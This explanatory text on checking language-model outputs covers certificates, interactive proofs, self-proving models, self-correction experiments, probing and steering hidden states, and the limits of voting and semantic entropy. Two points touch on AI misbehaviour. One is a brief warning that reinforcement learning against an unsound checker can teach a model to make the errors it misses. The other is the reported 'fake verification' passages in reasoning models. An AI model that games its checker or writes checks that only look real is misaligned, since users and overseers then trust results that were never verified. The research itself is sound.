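When the output is just "yes" or "no", a quick checker needs some form of evidence to judge it. If the checker could judge the answer without evidence, one could solve the problem without the generator by submitting "yes" and then "no" and seeing which the checker accepted.

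### Interactive proofs

For some claims, nobody knows a short certificate. An interactive proof replaces the certificate with a series of questions and answers. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. In their terms, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from an efficient verifier, which is the checker. The procedure must satisfy two conditions:

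- Completeness: if the output is correct, some prover can always get the checker to accept it.
- Soundness: if the output is wrong, no prover can get the checker to accept it with probability greater than a small number s.

Soundness has to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power and access to the checker's code. The coin-tossing procedure for graphs meets this standard. In an interactive proof, a theorem bounds how often a false claim can pass, whereas a person had to judge this for each check in the procedure described earlier for questioning a language model about a claim.

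The best-known technique is the sum-check protocol. Suppose that an alarm depends on 30 switches, and a generator claims that no setting of the switches triggers it. There are more than a billion settings, too many to try by hand and tedious even for a computer if each takes a while to evaluate. One can write the alarm's logic as a polynomial p in 30 variables that equals 1 for settings that trigger the alarm and 0 for the rest. The claim is then that the sum of p over all settings is 0. The checker and the generator do all their arithmetic modulo a large prime q, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by q. They proceed as follows:

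1. The generator sends a polynomial g(z) in one variable. It is supposed to be the sum of p over all settings of the other 29 switches, with z in place of the first.
2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The checker picks a random number r below q and asks the generator to show that the sum of p with r in the first position equals g(r). This is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer.
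4. After 30 rounds no sum is left, and the checker calculates a single value of p for itself.

If the claimed total is wrong, the generator can pass step 2 only by sending the wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points, so with a random r the generator's next claim will almost certainly be false too. This continues until the checker's own calculation exposes the error. The chance of missing it is at most 30 × d/q. If d is 3 and q is a prime just above two billion, that is less than one in 20 million.

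Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. This includes many problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. But the generator may have to do an impractical amount of work to answer the checker's questions. Researchers have therefore developed "doubly efficient" proofs, which limit the generator's work as well as the checker's, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies them to AI safety.

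### Models trained to satisfy a sound checker

A language model's answers do not usually come with proofs that a simple program can check. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to supply such proofs. They call a model self-proving if, for a large share of inputs, it produces an output and then gets a fixed, sound checker to accept it. That share, the model's *verifiability*, is an average over some distribution of inputs, whereas the checker's soundness holds for every input and every model. If a model's verifiability is v and the checker's soundness error is s, a fraction of at least v − s of the model's outputs are correct.

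Their experiment used greatest common divisors, with the same kind of certificate as in the example of 252 and 198. The checker never accepts a wrong answer. They trained a small, 6.3-million-parameter transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers the checker accepted |
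|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no certificates |
| Answers with certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | about 78% |
| Answers with certificates and working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own certificates, and training reinforced those the checker accepted. For the last row, the training examples also showed some of the intermediate steps in calculating the certificate.

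For these models, finding a correct answer and proving it correct were different skills. In the second row, more than a third of all outputs were correct answers without a valid certificate, so the checker had to reject them. The model in the last row produced an accepted answer 96% of the time, and a user could rely on every accepted answer. The model without certificates was right slightly more often, but nothing distinguished its few wrong answers from the correct ones.

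The task is far easier than any that requires a language model, since a few lines of ordinary code can produce both the answer and the certificate. Each new task also needs its own checker and, with these training methods, its own model. The experiment does show that a model can learn to produce certificates without weakening the guarantee, provided the checker is sound. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so if the checker misses certain errors, training may teach the model to make them.

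### Tasks with and without a sound checker

In each of these methods, the generator may supply evidence, but a sound checker must decide whether to accept it. The generator may write the certificate, answer the checker's questions and know the checker's code, but it must not control the checker's coin tosses, alter the input or change the rule for acceptance. A language model that reviews a certificate is not a sound checker unless someone has proved a bound on how often it accepts wrong ones. A model could write a sound checker, but someone would still have to establish that the checker was sound. None of the models in the *VerifierBench* tests wrote checking programs that rejected every invalid solution.

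Sound checkers exist for many well-defined tasks besides those already described:

| Claim | Evidence | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| This timetable breaks no rules | The timetable | Tests each rule |
| This production plan is the cheapest possible (when costs and limits are linear) | A solution to a related "dual" problem | Confirms that both solutions are allowed and have the same value |
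| This sorted list does not contain 57 | Two neighbouring entries, one below 57 and one above | Looks at the two entries |
| This statement follows from these axioms | A formal proof | Checks each step |

The third of these checks proves nothing if the list isn't actually sorted, and confirming that it is would require reading all of it.

Certifying that something does not exist can be much harder than certifying that it does. A valid timetable proves that a timetable is possible, but there is no known type of short certificate that works for every case where a timetable is impossible, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The generator could in principle prove impossibility through an interactive proof, but it might need far too long to carry it out.

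McConnell and colleagues prove that at least one task has no certifying algorithm that stops on every input. The task is to return the result of running a given program on given data, assuming that the program eventually halts. An ordinary algorithm can just run the program. A certifying algorithm that stops on every input would also have to stop when the assumption was false, and prove either that its answer was right or that the assumption had failed. Turing's argument about the halting problem rules this out. However, an algorithm that has to stop only when the assumption is true can supply certificates.

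McConnell and colleagues also show that any ordinary deterministic program that accepts every possible input can supply certificates if someone has a formal proof that it is correct. The certificate consists of the program, the proof and a record of the computation. This method has little practical use because certificates are most valuable when nobody has such a proof, but it means that finding certificates is never harder than proving the program correct.

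Many tasks given to language models have no sound checker because nobody has defined a correct output precisely enough. Examples include summarising a report fairly, giving good legal advice and judging whether code is easy to maintain. Mathematical arguments in ordinary prose are a borderline case. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) discloses that its authors used Claude Fable 5.1 to help with proofs in two appendices, then verified and refined the proofs themselves. Expert readers are an outside check, but they can miss a gap in a proof, and nobody knows exactly how often they do.

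The payroll function could have a sound checker. Each time the function counted the working days between two dates, a simple program could recount them from the company's calendar. This would expose the public holidays the function missed, provided that somebody had marked them in the calendar as non-working days.

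## Can a model find the errors in its own answer?

Many tasks have no sound checker, so pipelines often ask the model to check its own answer. To correct a wrong answer, the model must detect that something is wrong, locate the error, and repair it. For the payroll function, this would mean noticing that some counts are too high, finding the line that treats every weekday as a working day, and making the function consult the company's calendar. Detection is enough if the pipeline only accepts or rejects answers, but a model that revises its answers must be able to do all three and must also leave correct answers unchanged.

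### Why checking might be easier than answering

People can often recognise a correct answer that they could not have produced. For example, it can take a long search to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each line once. If language models are also better at checking answers than at producing them, a difference often called the generation–verification gap, they should be able to catch many of their own mistakes.

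Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a theorem that seems to support this hope. It concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a body of text and have had no further training. The proof turns such a model into a checker that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but wrong statements. The checker then faces a mixture of statements. Half are true and come from the language that the model imitates, and half are wrong and chosen uniformly at random. If err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the mixture that the checker misjudges, then

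err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their true share of the language. Both corrections are often small. A person's birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 50%. Since δ is zero here, the theorem implies that the model is wrong at least 99.7% of the time when it states the birthday, and its actual error rate is 364/365.

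Rearranging the inequality shows that, apart from the corrections, the checker's error rate is at most half the generator's. However, the checker is tested on random errors, and a model's own errors are not random. Suppose another model gives one wrong date 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 364 dates. The checker rejects 363 of the 364 wrong dates, but it accepts the one that makes up 90% of the model's wrong answers. A checker built from a generator's own probabilities tends to pass the errors that the generator is most likely to make. The theorem doesn't cover a model that reviews its answer in words, so experiments are needed to find out whether that works better.

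### Early experiments on self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models a question, told them to review their answer, and then asked the question again with the review included. On 200 grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 was right 95.5% of the time at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Rewording the review request did not help.

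Earlier studies had reported gains on the same sets of questions, but Huang and colleagues point out that those studies compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped the process as soon as the two matched. GPT-4 improved to 97.5% on the maths problems with this procedure. Checking against the reference answers showed which answers were wrong, so the model did not have to find its own errors, and stopping at a match prevented it from changing correct answers.

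That protection matters a great deal when a model is usually right. Let p be the accuracy before a review, g the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, so making 5% of the right answers wrong would have cancelled the benefit of correcting all nine errors. After one round of self-correction, it had 183 right answers, so it must have changed at least eight from right to wrong. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse.

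Some other reported gains came from better instructions. In one writing task with strict requirements, the revision prompt contained a fuller explanation of the requirements than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after self-correction.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems that an ordinary program can check exactly. The tasks were the Game of 24 (making 24 from four numbers using arithmetic), graph colouring, planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks ("Blocksworld"), and the same planning problems with obscure names for the objects and actions. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems per task, and either GPT-4 or the program decided whether to accept an attempt. The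 researchers also measured GPT-4's error rates when checking a larger pool of proposed solutions.

| Task | Solved at first attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as checker | Solved with program as checker | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
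| Renamed Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 approved only 30 of 500 proposed graph colourings, rejecting nearly all of the correct ones as well as the incorrect ones. Five of the 30 (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of all 500. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the colourings it approved were more likely to be correct, even though colourings are a standard example of something that is easy to check.

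In the Game of 24, GPT-4's approval was some evidence that a solution was correct. About 25% of the solutions in the pool were correct, compared with 72% of those it approved. This was not enough for problems on which only 5% of its first attempts were right. By the formula for r given earlier, the same error rates would make an approved solution only 29% likely to be correct. A checker that accepts a tenth of wrong solutions has about an 80% chance of accepting at least one of 15 wrong attempts, if its mistakes are independent. On Blocksworld, where GPT-4 was a moderately accurate checker and already solved 40% of the problems, self-critique raised its score to 55%.

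GPT-4 was also poor at locating errors. Its critiques of colourings often described lines that did not exist or gave points the wrong colours, while missing the real conflict. To test repair separately, Stechly and colleagues had the program supply different amounts of correct feedback. In graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 38% of the problems when the program reported only that an attempt was wrong, 37% when it identified the first error, and 34% when it listed every error. Asking the original question up to 15 times, with no feedback, gave 40%. GPT-4 evidently benefited from more attempts and a reliable program to recognise a correct one. On Blocksworld, however, identifying the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, so knowing where the error was did help GPT-4 repair it.

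Researchers have disagreed about whether models fail to detect errors or fail to locate them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites Kamoi and colleagues for the first view and Tyen and colleagues for the second. The results for GPT-4 suggest that both can be true, but they come from 2023 models. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such findings concern specific models, prompts and tasks and do not prove a universal inability to self-correct.

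### Planted errors and natural errors

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to correct it, or may have the ability but not use it. To distinguish the two, Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and let the model continue. For example, when the user claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, the model objected and gave the right sum, but when the same claim was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

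Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error of its own) / (accuracy after the same error by the user)

A model has a blind spot of 65% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error appears to be its own. The average for 14 openly available models was 64.5%. None of them were reasoning models, which are trained to produce long working before they answer. Two commercial models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

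Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were usually able to correct these errors. In reasoning models the blind spot was small or even negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. Datasets for ordinary chat models contain very few words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", whereas the typical example in two large datasets for reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test was largely mathematical but over 98% of these examples were not, so the training probably encouraged a habit of correcting errors and did not teach the model much mathematics.

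Tsui had planted these errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When Tsui presented these as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may have failed to detect them for some other reason. The score depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the models failed to detect, locate or repair a mistake.

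Other experiments show a similar gap between planted and natural errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let seven models begin a solution, had another model change a number, an operation or a phrase in it, and then let the original model continue. In one case, a Llama model noticed that the altered solution used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay when the problem gave 1.2, and recalculated. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 96.4% on undisturbed grade-school maths problems and 89.3% with planted errors. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 percentage points. One of these, the reasoning model QwQ, recovered to 66.4% when it had written the opening itself but only to 24.0% when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues suggest that its checking depended on a familiar style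 of text. They also acknowledge that their planted errors may have been easy to detect.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of reasoning models' working. On grade-school problems, three models based on R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the mistake and the wrong result it led to remained in the working. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases, compared with 42.7% for a small Qwen model. Where the mistake remained, a person reading the R1 models' working would have found no sign that they had detected or located it. The behaviour persisted on newly written problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

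The models rarely recovered from mistakes that had not been planted. The smallest R1 model's working led to a wrong result on 17.5% of the grade-school problems, and its final answer was right in about one in nine of those cases. For the other three models, that proportion ranged from one in 20 to one in 11.

One likely reason is that a planted error conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written, so the model can still work out the right continuation from the question. A natural error comes from the model's own computation, which may well produce it again. But models also make most of their natural errors on problems they find hard, which may account for part of the gap. In either case, a model's success with planted errors is a poor estimate of how many of its own errors it will catch.

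### Signals in the hidden states

A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, might contain signs of an error even when its answer contains no mention of one. Researchers often look for these signs with a probe, a simple classifier they train to tell two groups of hidden states apart.

Phan and colleagues trained probes to distinguish answers that followed corrupted working from answers that followed clean working. The best probes ranked a corrupted case above a clean one at least 99.6% of the time. But all the final answers in both groups were correct, so the probes had learned to recognise corrupted working rather than wrong answers. The hidden states also differed between corrupted cases where the model recovered and those where it did not, which suggests that they contain information beyond the presence of the planted mistake.

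The researchers then calculated the average difference between the two groups and added it to the hidden states while the models were working. This technique, called steering, made models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting the difference made them worse. Tsui found a different direction in the hidden states of two small models that reflects whether text belongs to the user or the model. Steering towards "user" made the models correct more errors in their own replies. But at the strongest setting, one model's accuracy on the simplest problems fell from 48.6% to 27.3%.

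These experiments are evidence that models don't always use their ability to detect errors. Phan and colleagues also cite research in which probes found information about the correctness of individual reasoning steps. Commercial models had labelled the steps as right or wrong, so the probes could be no more trustworthy than those labels.

A probe is also limited to what the model has computed. If neither the payroll agent's training nor its instructions contained the company's holidays, its hidden states cannot reveal which dates it has wrongly counted. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that written self-critique cannot identify the missing information when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge.

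### Training models to check their answers

Reasoning models often write passages that look like checks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that call most of these passages "fake verification" because they have little effect on the final answer. The paper investigates whether training can produce more effective checks.

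Researchers used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train two versions of each of three small Qwen models. One version received a reward for solving a problem correctly, and the other only for judging correctly whether one of its own solutions was right. A program determined the correct verdict by comparing each solution's final answer with a reference answer. The researchers then tested how accurately the models judged another model's solutions.

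| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems did not reliably make the models better at checking solutions. The smallest model barely improved and the middle one got worse. Training to check made all three better checkers, though for the largest it worked hardly better than training to solve. Models trained only to check also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. The largest averaged 38.4% across six tests when trained to check and 38.9% when trained to solve, and it used about a quarter as much text when trained to check. This supports the idea that a model can learn to check its work while it produces an answer, although even the best checker reported was wrong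 about three times in ten.

The labels in this experiment came from an outside check against reference answers that somebody had supplied. After training, the model judges new solutions without reference answers, so its verdict is again an internal check. How reliable that verdict is on a new task depends on how closely the task resembles the problems that had reference answers.

The labels also limited what the models could learn. Labels from a program that compares only final answers can teach a model to detect errors but not to locate them. They also mark a solution as correct when faulty reasoning happens to lead to the right number. Chen and colleagues also discarded every problem on which all of the model's attempts were wrong, because such problems were usually too hard to learn much from. This is a sensible way to make training more efficient, but it leaves out the model's consistent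 errors, which users of self-critique would especially want to catch.

### Acting on correct feedback

After an outside checker detects and locates an error, the model still has to fix it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability separately. They asked 19 models to write short texts under strict rules. The rules could require an exact number of words and certain phrases, require particular words in particular positions, or forbid some words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. For example, if the text was the wrong length, the program gave the current count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. Each model could revise up to eight times.

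When a program detected and located the rule violations for the models, their average success rate at repairing them, over three kinds of rules, ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0% and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 92.8%. Repair is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for the two strongest models on tasks of this type. Because the program found every violation, the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would have noticed one unaided. Repairing a short text with a known fault is also easier than repairing a program or an argument.

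The weaker models were worse at revising even when every model started from the same drafts. Jiang and colleagues asked models to revise these drafts to an exact length, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the models they compared it with. A model's size did not reliably predict its success. Across all the tasks, this Llama model succeeded 75.8% of the time, while a Qwen model four times as large succeeded only 56.0% of the time. Another Qwen model typically left the length unchanged when the program asked it to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20.

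When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and those that did were much less likely to succeed later. Removing the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and the list of violations changed how often models stopped repeating drafts, but did not reliably lead to more successful texts.

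## What does agreement between repeated answers show?

A pipeline can ask a model the original question again and compare the results, instead of asking it to criticise its answer. The model then doesn't have to describe its own mistakes, and nobody has to write tests or collect reference answers. The check works if wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next and right answers do not.

### Voting

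In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied the majority vote described earlier to multi-step problems. They showed the model worked examples so that it wrote out its reasoning before each answer, then counted only the final answers.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he travelled between the stops. When Google's PaLM model chose the most probable word at every step, its solution left out the second stop and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. Voting among 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. To explain such gains, Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct reasoning tends to converge on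 one answer, while faulty reasoning goes wrong in different ways.

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that each sample is independently right with probability p. A vote of 15 samples is right if at least eight of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 15. The majority is right about 79% of the time if p is 60%, but only about 21% of the time if p is 40%. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Adding samples makes the majority more likely to match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If p were 60% for half the questions and 40% for the other half, average accuracy would stay at 50% however many samples the model produced.

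When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model that is right just 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. For example, if seven wrong answers each had a probability of 10%, the right one would win, given enough samples. But if a single wrong answer had a probability of 40%, it would win, even though the model would be just as accurate.

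Choosing the most common of several answers can help on some questions and hurt on others. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average rose because a minority of questions gained a lot, one of them by 70 percentage points.

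### Comparing answers by meaning

Voting needs short answers that are easy to match. For longer text, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compare one passage with other passages that the model writes in response to the same request. For each sentence in the first passage, a language model judges whether each of the other passages supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

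S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Manakul and colleagues tested a method that checks each sentence a model writes against other passages generated by the same model. The method assumes that a model's accounts of something it knows will be consistent, while invented details will differ between passages. Each sentence's score is the share of passages that do not support it, so a sentence that 15 of 20 passages support scores 0.25. A high score suggests that the model invented the claim. The test used 238 encyclopaedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which human annotators had found 73% of the 1,908 sentences wholly or partly inaccurate. The method detected inaccurate sentences better than methods based on the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to its own words.

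A related method measures how widely the meanings of the answers vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model gives ten answers to a question. A second program groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The semantic entropy is then

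SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the ten answers that fall into the group. If the answers split five and five between two meanings, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or about 0.69. Ten different meanings give 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether that meaning is true or false.

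Disagreement is therefore more conclusive than agreement. If a question has one right answer and ten samples split evenly between two incompatible answers, at least five are wrong, whereas ten matching samples may all be right or all be wrong. The program that groups answers by meaning can also make mistakes. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year 1998, the program treated these compatible answers as different in meaning, and the entropy was high.

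Farquhar and colleagues report their results as an AUROC, the area under a curve that plots a detector's hits against its false alarms. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score, here a lower entropy, than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A method that scores below 0.5 tends to rate wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

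Semantic entropy is designed to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, such as when a model asked about the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right molecular target and sometimes a similar wrong one. Its stated scope excludes answers that are consistently wrong because of errors in the training data or systematic faults in reasoning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, because models tend to repeat those misconceptions confidently.

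### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated mistakes separately. For each question, they took 15 random samples and the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next word. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

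An error can meet the definition even if the model could have answered differently. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row. The number of self-consistent errors also depends on how much randomness the sampling allows, and Tan and colleagues used a fairly low setting.

Nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters answered science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

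This trend makes agreement less useful as a check. Suppose a small model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 60 of those errors are self-consistent. A larger model gets 120 wrong, also with 60 self-consistent errors. Each model gives 15 matching samples on 90% of the questions it answers correctly. A pipeline that accepts only unanimous answers would accept 20% of the small model's wrong answers and 50% of the large model's. This filter raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 70% to 91% for the small model, but only from 88% to 93% for the large one. The large model is 18 percentage points more accurate overall, but its unanimous answers are only about 2 points more accurate.

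Tan and colleagues also tested how well several methods separate correct answers from each kind of error. The results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on SciQ were:

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
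| Probe trained on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. If the samples behind a wrong answer all have the same meaning, its entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. The other methods don't compare repeated samples, so their lower scores on self-consistent errors are more informative. Those scores suggest that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers in other ways, including the model's word probabilities and hidden states.

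The probe still did much better than guessing, so the hidden states contained some evidence of these errors, but it needed training on answers that somebody had already marked right or wrong. Adding a probe of a different model's hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. In one comparison, a Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model had made a self-consistent error.

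### Newer and larger models

All nine of these models date from 2024, and the largest is small by current standards. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined agreement in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, but did not use Tan and colleagues' strict definition. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and on the AIME, a mathematics competition, for a total of 265,000 samples. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

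On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall, so it was only slightly more accurate when agreement was strong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often, in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, and Ding concedes that some of the questions may have faulty answer keys. In a smaller rerun with known versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini model but no more accurate. In an exploratory test of newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. Agreement can evidently be much better evidence of correctness for one model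 than for another, and it isn't always better for the larger model.

Reasoning models may be more prone to repeated errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the training was identical in both conditions. For each question with at least two wrong answers among eight samples, he calculated the probability that two of the wrong answers, drawn at random, would match:

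C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ the number that gave wrong answer a. For example, if three wrong samples give 12 and two give 15, C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. On the MATH-500 problems, the larger model's average C was 0.30 without reasoning and 0.49 with it. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, over two models and five sets of questions. It still did when Althoubi included only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase isn't just because the questions the model still gets wrong with reasoning are harder.

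Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. As a result, voting was about as useful with reasoning as without it. On MATH-500, it recovered around a quarter of the accuracy that a single sample had missed. Weighting each vote by a measure of the model's confidence was not reliably better than a simple majority in any of 280 combinations of methods, models and question sets.

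The strongest models may make too few errors for voting to help much. On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, five large models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97% to 99% of 1,037 questions correctly with a single sample. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that taking five samples made no meaningful difference. But even correcting every error would have raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

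### Stability and truth

Wrong answers could agree because a model has a fixed preference on each question, or because something links the samples within a run. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate the two using Ding's data. They used some of the runs on each question to estimate how often GPT-4.1 chose each answer. They then simulated independent samples with those probabilities and compared the agreement behind wrong majorities in the simulation with that in a run they had held back. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the real agreement on the science questions and 59% to 78% on the mathematics. In their own tests of five openly available models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

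A model's repeated answers to a question behave much like independent draws from one fixed distribution. Because they share that distribution, they are not independent evidence that an answer is right. Taking 50 samples instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give, but no further information about whether that answer is right. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification".

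Even the preference may have little to do with the answer's content. Ding reordered the options in 48 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Some answers that looked stable when the model saw the same prompt 50 times depended on the letter beside them. Varying the prompt is therefore a stricter test than repeating it, although a model with a misconception can still give the same wrong answer in every order.

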